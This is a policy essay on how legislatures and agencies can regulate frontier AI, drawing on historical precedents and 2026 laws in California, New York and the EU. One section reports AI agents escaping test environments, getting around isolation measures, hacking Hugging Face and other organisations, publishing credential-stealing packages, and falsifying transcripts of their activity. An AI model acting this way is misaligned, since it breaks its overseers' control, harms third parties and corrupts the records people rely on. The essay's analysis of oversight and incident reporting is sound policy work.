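A trigger can also depend on the cost of complying with the law. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect future AI systems to do much regulatory compliance work cheaply and without supervision. They propose "automatability triggers", under which a rule takes effect only when AI tools can do that work. Start-ups would benefit most, since large firms can already afford compliance staff. But because this kind of trigger depends on the cost of compliance, the rule would not yet be in effect if the danger came first.

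### Radical optionality

The drafted rule would be useless without an Institute able to run the test. Winter and Bullock propose building such bodies now and holding back on restrictive rules until they are clearly needed, a strategy they call radical optionality. It rests on four assumptions that also appear in the arguments for acting early: AI may transform society within ten years, nobody knows what it will be able to do by then, governments will have to oversee it to some degree, and they need years to build the capacity.

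Winter and Bullock write for readers who already think the ten-year forecast is possible, and they do not defend it. They concede that most of their recommendations would be redundant if AI progress stalls.

Winter and Bullock's first priority is for developers to publish some facts about their models and send more sensitive ones to a government agency in confidence. Outside researchers could study what companies published, while trade secrets would go only to officials able to protect them. Independent audits would follow once this worked. As an example of a light reporting duty, Winter and Bullock cite a rule that the Biden administration proposed, which they estimate would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the details but did not object to the basic idea.

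Employees are another source of information, and Winter and Bullock want the law to protect those who report a serious danger even when their employer has broken no law. An early version of Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. A company could probably have legally released a similar model without warning anyone. A law that protected only reports of illegal conduct would not have helped an employee who tried to stop the release.

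The government also needs to test models itself. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation does this, and Winter and Bullock would establish it in statute, increase its funding, and subsidise independent testers such as METR. Once a foreign rival has a copy of a dangerous model, the government can no longer control how people use it. To keep foreign governments from stealing models, Winter and Bullock propose detailed voluntary security standards, with compliance as a condition of federal grants and contracts.

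All of this requires skilled staff. AI companies may offer salaries many times higher than a government's, and American federal hiring is slow. Winter and Bullock suggest better pay, faster hiring and a reserve of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency. They note that Britain's AI Security Institute receives roughly ten times as much funding as its American counterpart.

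Winter and Bullock would also delay federal override of state law. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for up to ten years. Congress had not adopted any federal rules to replace the state laws. It had passed only 27 laws in 2023, so Winter and Bullock thought Congress was unlikely to reverse an override or pass replacement rules soon.

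### Whether preparation costs almost nothing

Winter and Bullock claim that their measures would have a "negligible" effect on innovation, because taxpayers would bear nearly all of the cost. This is convincing for confidential reports about tests that companies already run, but less so for audits and security standards. Winter and Bullock admit that audits are somewhat more burdensome, and security standards tied to federal contracts are hardly voluntary for a company that depends on those contracts. They also accept that whistleblower laws would lead to some frivolous lawsuits. But even together, these burdens are far smaller than those of a licence or a moratorium.

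They are much less careful with public money. They argue that the stakes are high enough to justify spending on a measure even if there is a 95 percent chance that the money will be wasted. That argument would justify almost any programme, so a legislature can't use it to choose between a good one and a bad one. Skilled testers are also scarce, and a government that sends them to a useless project wastes their time as well as their salaries.

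The essay considers the objection that regulators who are given new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock grant that they cannot rule this out, but reply that elected politicians should supervise the agencies and that the power to read a report or run a test is hard to abuse. Most of the powers on the list are hard to abuse, though a reporting duty can, as they acknowledge, grow until it becomes a real burden.

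Another objection is that letting an agency skip public consultation so it can respond faster weakens democratic legitimacy, because the public loses its chance to comment. Winter and Bullock think governments must balance speed against consultation, and that an unprepared government is the greater threat to democracy. In a panic, such a government might take over the whole industry and run it in secret, as the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner has predicted the US government will.

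They worry most that a government will use its new capacity to entrench itself or punish its opponents, so they propose no expansion of emergency powers such as those in the Defense Production Act. They cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government misused powers meant for foreign adversaries against a domestic company. But they acknowledge that officials might need such powers in a real emergency, and that nobody has solved this problem. One partial remedy they suggest is to forbid officials to use AI systems that would carry out illegal orders.

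They argue against leaving the job to industry. A group of companies might well write better safety standards than a government, they say, but it could not make an unwilling company follow them.

### Whether preparation alone comes too late

Bullock (2026) concedes that radical optionality "does not go far enough" for people who are confident that strict early regulation would do more good than harm. He thinks they should support it anyway because it is better than what exists. In the longer essay, he and Winter add that a treaty against frontier AI or a moratorium on data centres has no realistic chance of becoming law soon.

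This is a fair argument for supporting preparation, but it does not show that preparation would be enough. Whether it would be enough depends on how much warning a government gets. The figures in this invented example are counted in months from the first clear warning.

| | Passing a statute | Writing rules and tests | Hiring and training staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 12 | 18 | 6 | 36 |
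| Preparation only | 12 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| Preparation and a standby power | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the warning came two years before the harm, preparation would be enough, and the legislature could avoid giving officials a dangerous power in advance. Only the standby power would work in time if the warning came six months before, because preparation doesn't speed up the vote. Given the 27 laws of 2023, twelve months for a statute may be optimistic.

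The time needed to build capacity is also a problem for Winter and Bullock. If building capacity takes years, and Lifland and colleagues are right that AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027, a government that starts preparing in December 2026 will not finish in time. It would have to rely on its existing staff and on restrictions simple enough for them to enforce. If the slower forecasts are right and general AI arrives around 2050, there is plenty of time. Radical optionality is therefore best suited to a world where transformative AI is several years away.

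Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may at some point no longer be enough, but they do not specify how a government would recognise that point. They do recommend if-then rules as one form of flexible law. A narrow rule like the drafted one would fill much of the gap. It would also be harder to abuse than a general emergency power, because officials could use it only to delay the release of one model that had failed a published test.

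### California's $100 million threshold

Triggers can go out of date quickly. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, one of the best reasoning models of its time. The company had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model R1 was built on.

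The two figures are not quite comparable, because DeepSeek's leaves out earlier research and trial runs. But even if the true cost was ten times higher, the model would have fallen well below the threshold. If the bill had become law, the legislature would have had to pass another one to correct it. Winter and Bullock expect that this would have taken many months, if it succeeded at all.

Earlier versions of the bill had a definition that was easier to update and did not depend on cost. Lawmakers probably added the $100 million threshold to reassure start-ups that the law would not apply to them. A cost threshold also lets a company tell from its own budget, before training begins, whether the law will apply, whereas nobody can test what a model can do until it has been built.

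Winter and Bullock would let an agency define "frontier model" and update the definition, since an agency can change a regulation faster than a legislature can amend a statute. But this weakens accountability, because voters cannot remove the officials who decide which companies the law covers. The US Supreme Court has also become less willing to let Congress delegate such important decisions. Winter and Bullock would therefore keep the agency's power narrow and have elected politicians supervise it.

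But an agency's power to change the threshold can be too narrow to work. If the California legislature had let an agency lower the threshold by up to half each year, the agency would have needed more than four years to get from $100 million to $6 million. DeepSeek made the threshold outdated in a few months. It would be better to let the agency change the figure by any amount, but have each change lapse after a year unless the legislature confirmed it.

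It also matters which parts of the definition the agency may change. Under the EU AI Act, officials have wide discretion to decide which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", but they cannot switch from regulating models to regulating companies. As a result, Winter and Bullock point out, it is often unclear whether a company that modifies an existing model has made a new one and taken on all the duties that follow.

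California's SB 1047 used cost as a substitute for danger because danger is hard to measure. A law that relies on a substitute can miss dangerous cases, as SB 1047 would have. It can also cover harmless ones, and may then keep restricting people long after the reason for it has gone.

### The Locomotive Act had an end date

Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 lasted a long time, but Parliament seems to have passed it as a temporary law. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, a member of the House of Commons asked in July 1867 whether the government would renew several Acts due to expire that year, including the "Locomotives on Roads Act", evidently the Act of 1865. The Chancellor of the Exchequer replied that a bill on expiring laws would appear that night.

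Parliament had lighter options when it passed the Act. Under an earlier Act of 1861, a minister could limit the hours when steam engines used the roads in a particular district if people there complained of danger. The minister, Sir George Grey, told the Commons in April 1865 that he had never banned the engines anywhere, but had confined them to the night in several districts. This pleased residents but annoyed farmers who needed to move engines between farms. The new bill replaced this power with a speed limit and a walking attendant throughout the country.

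Some members doubted that the danger justified this. According to Hansard, one said that engines had used the narrow streets of Rochester and Chatham for seven years without an accident. Another thought the owners' liability for accidents was the real protection, and a third wanted to leave the matter to local authorities. Others worried about frightened horses and weak bridges, and there had been some fatal accidents. Nobody had much evidence about the attendant. The members voted 90 to 32 that he should walk at most sixty yards ahead, but the Act as passed made sixty yards the minimum.

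Parliament revised the rules slowly. According to *Locomotive Acts*, it dropped the flag in 1878, though The Independent dates the end of the flag to 1896. After the 1878 change, Parliament still required someone to walk at least twenty yards ahead and kept the old speed limits, so the change did little for a faster vehicle.

In 1896, Parliament narrowed the definition by exempting vehicles that weighed less than three tons and gave off no visible smoke or vapour (vLex, *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896*). This released the motor car but kept the old rules for the heavy steam engines that had worried people in 1865. If Parliament had included a weight limit from the start, the law would probably never have held back the car.

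The old Act stayed in force for the heavy engines. An index to Hansard lists it in debates on bills to continue expiring laws in 1897, 1902 and 1912, and again in 1922, 57 years after it was passed, in a debate on Acts "to be continued temporarily".

### Fifty-three years without supersonic flight

In 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States. It wanted to protect people from sonic booms, the thunder-like cracks heard when shock waves from these aircraft reach the ground. A limit on how loud the boom could be would have been less restrictive, because it would have allowed aircraft to fly faster than sound if they did so quietly.

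But the FAA may not have been able to set a noise limit in 1973. According to *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the agency's proposal to replace the ban, researchers could not then identify a level of boom that people would find acceptable. The FAA could have avoided that problem by prohibiting only flights whose boom reached the ground, but the technology for monitoring and controlling booms was also limited. The agency said at the time that it did not object to speed itself and that flights without a boom on the ground might one day be possible. The ban may therefore have been the least restrictive option available when the FAA adopted it.

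The FAA set no date for reviewing its ban on civil supersonic flight over land. Companies could get special permission for research and test flights in isolated areas, but airlines could not use it to carry passengers, so manufacturers had little reason to build a quieter aircraft for American routes. In 1990 the FAA proposed noise limits for supersonic aircraft at take-off and landing, then withdrew them in 1994 because it wanted more research. In 2018 Congress told the agency to lead the development of rules for supersonic flight. The agency's first step, in 2021, was to simplify the application process for test flights.

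President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on June 6, 2025. A year later, the FAA proposed a rule that would let an airline fly at any speed if the boom's pressure at the ground stayed below 0.11 pounds per square foot, about one twenty-thousandth of ordinary air pressure. The airline would have to show by measurement or modelling that it could stay within the limit, but would not need approval for each flight. The limit is so low that the boom would have to hardly reach the ground. The FAA has therefore left it to a second rule to settle how loud a boom people will accept, which it could not determine in 1973.

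The public could comment until August 17, 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* reports that Congress was also considering a bill on the subject. Beveridge & Diamond's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* notes that environmental and noise groups were preparing to oppose the change. The FAA's *Supersonic Flight* gives mid-2027 as the target for finishing both rules. The 1973 ban remains in force until the agency issues a final rule or Congress acts.

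### Whether sunset clauses lead to real review

A sunset clause would have forced the FAA to defend its ban every few years. But this might have changed nothing, because a legislature can renew a law without thinking about it, as the Locomotive Act shows.

Ireland's new parliament inherited the British habit of renewing expiring laws in batches. In December 1922 a member introduced a bill to continue one such batch. He said it contained nothing controversial and described the laws as "very largely routine measures" that the British Parliament had passed every year "as a matter of course" (Oireachtas, 1922). But someone had reviewed the list, because the bill renewed only the first section of an Act from the start of the First World War and dropped its harsher restrictions.

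Sunset clauses have had mixed results in the United States too. Congress set an end date for several surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and renewed them repeatedly. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency was using one of them to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. When the powers came up for renewal in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. The sunset clause gave legislators an occasion to act, but they had renewed the powers at earlier deadlines, when they knew less.

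Some laws have a sunset clause, which ends them on a set date unless the legislature renews them. In 1994 Congress banned certain semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and it let the ban lapse in 2004 while people still disagreed about whether it was saving lives. A sunset clause favours whoever wants the law to end, because in a legislature that passes few laws it is easier to block a renewal than to win one. This is useful when the danger may turn out to be imaginary, but harmful when the danger is still growing.

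These cases are too few to show how often renewal is routine, but they suggest how to write a better clause. The bills that continued the Locomotive Act bundled many laws together. A separate vote on each law would make it harder to renew one without noticing. Legislators also need something new to consider. A duty to review would provide this without depending on a leak, by requiring an agency to publish a report on the danger and the available alternatives some months before the vote.

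The legislature could also require a review without setting an expiry date. The law would then stay in force if the legislature did nothing, which is safer if the danger is real. But the agency that writes the review may be the one that would lose staff and powers if the law ended, so an outside body would be a better author. The law on nuclear control had neither an expiry date nor a required review, and Congress did not loosen it until 1954.

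### Moving the burden of proof

A law can also begin by requiring developers to prove that their technology is safe and later require the government to prove that it is dangerous. This shift fits the evidence if each year of research makes a hidden defect less likely. Suppose a technology initially has a 5 percent chance of having a hidden defect, and each year of research has an 80 percent chance of finding the defect if it exists. If the first year of research finds nothing, the chance of a defect falls to about 1 percent. If the second year also finds nothing, it falls to about 0.2 percent, assuming the two years' tests are independent.

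The earlier example of the value of waiting assumed a benefit of 10 and a possible loss of 500. At a 5 percent chance of that loss, the expected loss is 25, so the technology is too dangerous to allow. At 1 percent, the expected loss is about 5, and the legislature should allow it. A statute could reflect this change by placing the burden of proof on developers for the first year or two and on the government afterwards.

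The change should depend on the research as well as on how much time has passed. If nobody looks for the defect, the chance that it exists is still 5 percent after two years without incident. But if only the agency can run the tests, it could keep the burden on developers indefinitely by never starting them. The legislature could let companies pay for the tests, have independent scientists run them, and move the burden once those scientists publish the results.

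## The light instruments already applied to frontier AI

As of December 2026, no law in the United States or the European Union requires developers to prove that a frontier model is safe before releasing it. Developers must instead publish information and report certain incidents, and several have made voluntary promises to the US government. These light instruments had their first serious trial in 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations.

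### Disclosure in California and New York

California's *SB 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply to developers of these models whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework describing how it tests for catastrophic risks, reduces them, uses outside evaluators and protects its models from theft. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

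With each new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any risk assessments of models it uses internally.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk counts only if the model would do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by evading human control.

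A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Only four kinds of event count:

- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
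- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

In California, each company writes its own safety framework, and the state sets no required level of safety. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its framework, failing to report an incident or making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only the Attorney General can sue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the clause on fines does not mention them.

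The Act also protects employees who report a catastrophic danger even if their employer has broken no law, as Winter and Bullock recommend. But this protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so an engineer on another team who reported the same danger would not be covered.

Earlier drafts of California's SB 53 were stricter. One would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). An analysis by the California State Assembly records that amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law's strategy as starting with transparency to build evidence for future regulation. Narrowing the reportable incidents worked against that strategy, because it removed warnings that arrive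 before anyone is hurt.

New York's RAISE Act copies most of California's definitions but does not take effect until January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and the final, amended version in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The original maximums were $10 million and $30 million, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

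New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists the company's contacts and, if the company is privately held, everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it. The requirement works more like a register than a licence, because the statement contains nothing about whether a model is safe. A company that fails to file may owe $1,000 a day. More importantly, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules that require further reports, including information gathered after an incident.

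### Reports, evaluation and fines in the European Union

The EU AI Act has a lower threshold and much larger fines. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate and adversarially test them, assess and reduce their risks, protect them against theft, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed.

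Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU and fine the provider. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Faisal reports in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
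|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Training computation | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption of systemic risk |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in danger | "Without undue delay" |
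| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |

For a company with $50 billion in annual sales, an EU fine of 3 percent would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. A company that wanted to hide an embarrassing incident might treat California's fine as a minor expense, but it could hardly treat the EU's that way.

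### Promises to the US government

The federal government has relied on voluntary review. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. On June 2 President Trump ordered officials to design a wider scheme. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, calls this a fundamental shift from the administration's hands-off approach. Trump had recently backed away from another proposed order on AI safety. That proposal was partly a response to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous for public release.

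Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that an earlier draft proposed 90 days of access, and that the White House postponed a signing ceremony in May over fears for American competitiveness.

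Officials finished the testing framework in about two months. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on August 3 that a White House official confirmed the framework was finished but gave no details about its contents. Some secrecy is sensible, because a published hacking test would help developers train models to pass it. But outsiders who do not know the terms cannot tell whether a company has followed them.

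On September 29, Trump signed an accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor and a board committee to consider the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord says it may later make sense to turn these steps into law. The companies also promised to protect against models gaining unintended access to other systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

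The accord had no dates until December 3. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the ones the companies then accepted:

| Date | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
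| January 31, 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

If the companies keep these promises, they will have auditors three years before California's abandoned clause would have required them. But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Under the accord, their reports go to the company's own board. A regulator might never see a bad report, and could not use it to stop anything.

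### How the agents got out

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The agents were supposed to have no internet access, but they escaped from the test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, reports that the incident involved roughly 1,200 agents, about 700 of which took part in the attack. The agents also got around measures meant to isolate them from each other, and some falsified transcripts of their activity.

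Other cases followed or came to light later. The table gives what is known about how authorities found out.

| Date | What happened | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a library of shared software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials | OpenAI did not report it to the AI Office |
| June 2026 | Agents breached an Australian government health portal | OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office |
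| July 2026 | OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI announced it and told the AI Office |
| Summer 2026 | An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations | Anthropic announced it and gave the AI Office documents |

Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute also announced serious failures to contain agents that summer, according to LawAI. The institute is a government body whose job is to test AI safely, so its failure suggests that public ownership may not solve the problem.

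The public learned of the Hugging Face and Anthropic cases from the companies' own announcements. The legal duty may have encouraged OpenAI to tell the AI Office, but OpenAI did not tell the office about RubyGems, so the office could not rely on the duty to learn of incidents. At an event in August, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI argued that "voluntary reports from AI companies have proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reports, powers to investigate and more information on how companies use models internally.

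### Why the European duty might not have covered Hugging Face

The AI Act requires providers to report "serious incidents", but lawmakers wrote the definition for finished AI systems with a particular purpose, such as software for sorting job applications. They did not adapt it when they later added rules for general-purpose models. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

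- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

LawAI considers each of these criteria. Nobody died, Hugging Face does not count as critical infrastructure, and nothing public suggests a serious enough breach of fundamental rights. The remaining criterion is harm to property, but "property" in this part of the Act seems to mean physical objects, and the agents broke into computers without physically damaging them. On a literal reading, OpenAI therefore had no duty to report one of the year's most alarming AI incidents.

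The Commission has tried to fix this. Its guidelines treat "serious cybersecurity breaches" related to a model as serious incidents, including cyberattacks and a model copying itself out of a secure environment. The Code of Practice has a similar rule. LawAI finds this reading convincing because the duty is meant to inform regulators about systemic risks, and a model that copies itself is clearly an attacker as well as a target. But neither document binds a court, and a company facing a fine of 3 percent of its turnover would have good reason to argue for the literal reading.

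Another difficulty is that the Act mainly covers models that a company has placed on the EU market, and the agents that did most of the damage ran on an internal model that OpenAI says it never intended to release. Some of the other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9, while the incident was under way. LawAI argues that Sol's involvement is enough to create a duty to report, because the Act covers indirect causes, and that a useful report would have to describe the internal model too. If OpenAI had used only the internal model, the argument for that duty would have been much weaker.

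Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, notes that lawyers disagree about what the Act covers. Whoever is right, the legal duty should not depend on which of a company's models was involved in an attack.

California's law probably would not have covered the incident either. Nobody was hurt, and there is no evidence that the damage approached $1 billion. The falsified transcripts might count as deception, but the law would have applied only if OpenAI had concluded that they showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, and a developer can easily persuade itself that they did not. It is also not publicly known whether the internal model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. If it did not, an incident involving that model alone would fall outside the law, however much damage it did.

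Even a report that California required could be very short. It must contain the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether the model was in internal use, and a "short and plain" description. Corrections are optional. LawAI finds nothing in SB 53 that would let the Office of Emergency Services order a technical investigation or warn other developers whose test environments have the same weakness. The public will get only an anonymized yearly summary, with the first due on January 1, 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York uses the same four categories of incident, so its shorter deadline would not have helped, although its office could later demand more detail by regulation.

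### What the authorities could do

The AI Office could do the most, but its powers took effect late. The reporting duty applied in July, but the Commission could not enforce it until August 2. In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, disclosed that the office had asked companies for information about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic after officials decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were inadequate.

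Stanciuc reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) that the Commission was still assessing the replies on December 6 and could open formal investigations that month. Faisal adds that the decision may slip into January. The Commission would then have taken about six months from the Hugging Face attack to open a case, which is quick for European law but slow compared with the pace of AI development. Imposing a fine would take longer.

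In the United States, the obvious law to apply is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. LawAI thinks prosecutors have a plausible case but would have to settle hard questions about intent, because a company whose agent breaks out of a test did not send it to attack anybody. The June order directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which suits a criminal who uses an agent to attack a bank better than a developer who loses control of an agent. LawAI suggests that Congress extend the Act to developers who recklessly let their agents gain unauthorised access.

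The voluntary federal tests might not have helped either. Developers offer a model for review before they give it to partners, but the main model in the Hugging Face attack was for OpenAI's own use. It escaped during the kind of test that reviewers want companies to run. The AI Act requires providers to run adversarial tests. A law that requires more dangerous tests without setting a standard for containing them could increase the risk of such escapes.

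### When a company restrains itself

A company can also hold back without any law or agreement. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend.

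Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

The AI Futures Project, which produced the short forecasts described earlier, modelled the effect of the training delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026). Its median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, which means Anthropic gives up 14 to 21 days of training time for each day of postponement. Such a short postponement is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors remain free to carry on.

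If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its models harder to steal, the benefit could last for years, which the estimate of 2 to 3 days does not include. But outsiders cannot easily check how the company spends the time, and it can resume training whenever it likes. Scientists kept to the 1974 pause on gene splicing partly because they depended on each other for grants and publications, whereas an AI company depends more on investors and customers, who may reward whichever company keeps training.

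SB 53 could make such promises somewhat more reliable. If a large developer wrote a 14-day wait into its published framework, California could fine it for ignoring the wait. The company could still change the framework, but it would have to publish its reasons. The fine is small, but a company that had advertised its caution would probably be embarrassed to explain such a change.

### Which failures come from lightness

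The light instruments have produced some results while leaving developers free to build and sell new models. Large developers in California now have to follow safety frameworks that used to be voluntary, the AI Office knows about the Hugging Face attack and can demand answers, and the companies have accepted dates for outside auditors. Brookings' description of SB 53 as a way to gather evidence is fair in this respect, because legislators have already learned from the incidents of 2026 what the law should have covered.

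The gaps in reporting come mostly from poor drafting. A duty to report every escape from a test environment is hardly more restrictive than a duty to report only escapes that injure people. Governor Newsom's administration seems to accept this. LawAI reports that Executive Order N-9-26 directs California officials to recommend a new definition of a critical safety incident that would cover cases like the Hugging Face incident. LawAI wants developers to report theft of unreleased weights, autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of controls, whether or not anyone is harmed. LawAI would also apply the duty to all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, so that more efficient training does not make the threshold obsolete.

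These changes would produce more reports, some about trivial events. An agent that briefly reaches a harmless website it was supposed to avoid has evaded a control. If officials receive thousands of such reports, they may overlook an important one. LawAI prefers events that anyone can observe to judgements about catastrophic risk, which makes the duty clearer but does not fully solve the problem of trivial reports. A regulator could let developers group minor cases into a monthly list while reporting attacks on outsiders immediately.

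LawAI suggests that Europe copy aviation, where people who report a mistake can be protected from punishment. This would encourage companies to report doubtful cases, though the protection would have to exclude a company that kept reporting the same failure without fixing it.

Weak enforcement explains less of the record so far. The EU's powers were new, and California could not enforce a duty that did not apply. Weak enforcement will explain more if the Commission finds a clear breach and does nothing, or if the six companies miss their dates in December and January without consequences. Legislators chose California's low maximum fine in advance, and a larger fine would not restrict a company that obeyed the law.

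It is harder to blame the drafting of the laws for the failure to prevent the attacks. If OpenAI had been required to report the RubyGems incident within 15 days, officials would have received the report by mid-June, some weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. They might have asked how OpenAI contained its agents, and OpenAI might have found the weakness. But California had no power to order a safer test environment and the Commission could not yet enforce anything, so prevention would still have depended on OpenAI.

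A narrow safety standard would have addressed the danger more directly. For example, a legislature could require developers to run hacking tests only on machines with no physical connection to the internet. This would make some tests slower and less realistic, because agents often need outside tools, but it would not affect training or ordinary products. The rule would restrict developers more than a reporting requirement but far less than a licence for every model. The standards the six companies have promised by January 31 could serve as a first draft if the companies show them to officials and the auditors find that they work.

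## Comparing the AI bills before the US Congress

After AI agents escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026, members of Congress began to propose laws that would let the federal government stop a dangerous model. By mid-September the two chambers had dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Five proposals from that autumn cover most of the range from light to heavy control. Anthropic wrote one and showed it to lawmakers privately. The others are the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act, and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar.

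None of the bills is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by September 17, but none had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not passed when a new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, expect Democrats to control the new Congress. That may help, since Democrats lead most of these efforts, but President Trump could still veto a bill. Any estimate of lead time therefore has to include at least several months in Congress.

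### Anthropic's draft

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill on October 16. Under this draft, officials could stop a company from releasing or using a model only where there was a foreseeable, imminent risk that it would do over $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for the order, and that no other agency or official could suspend a model.

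Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically check each company and its models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

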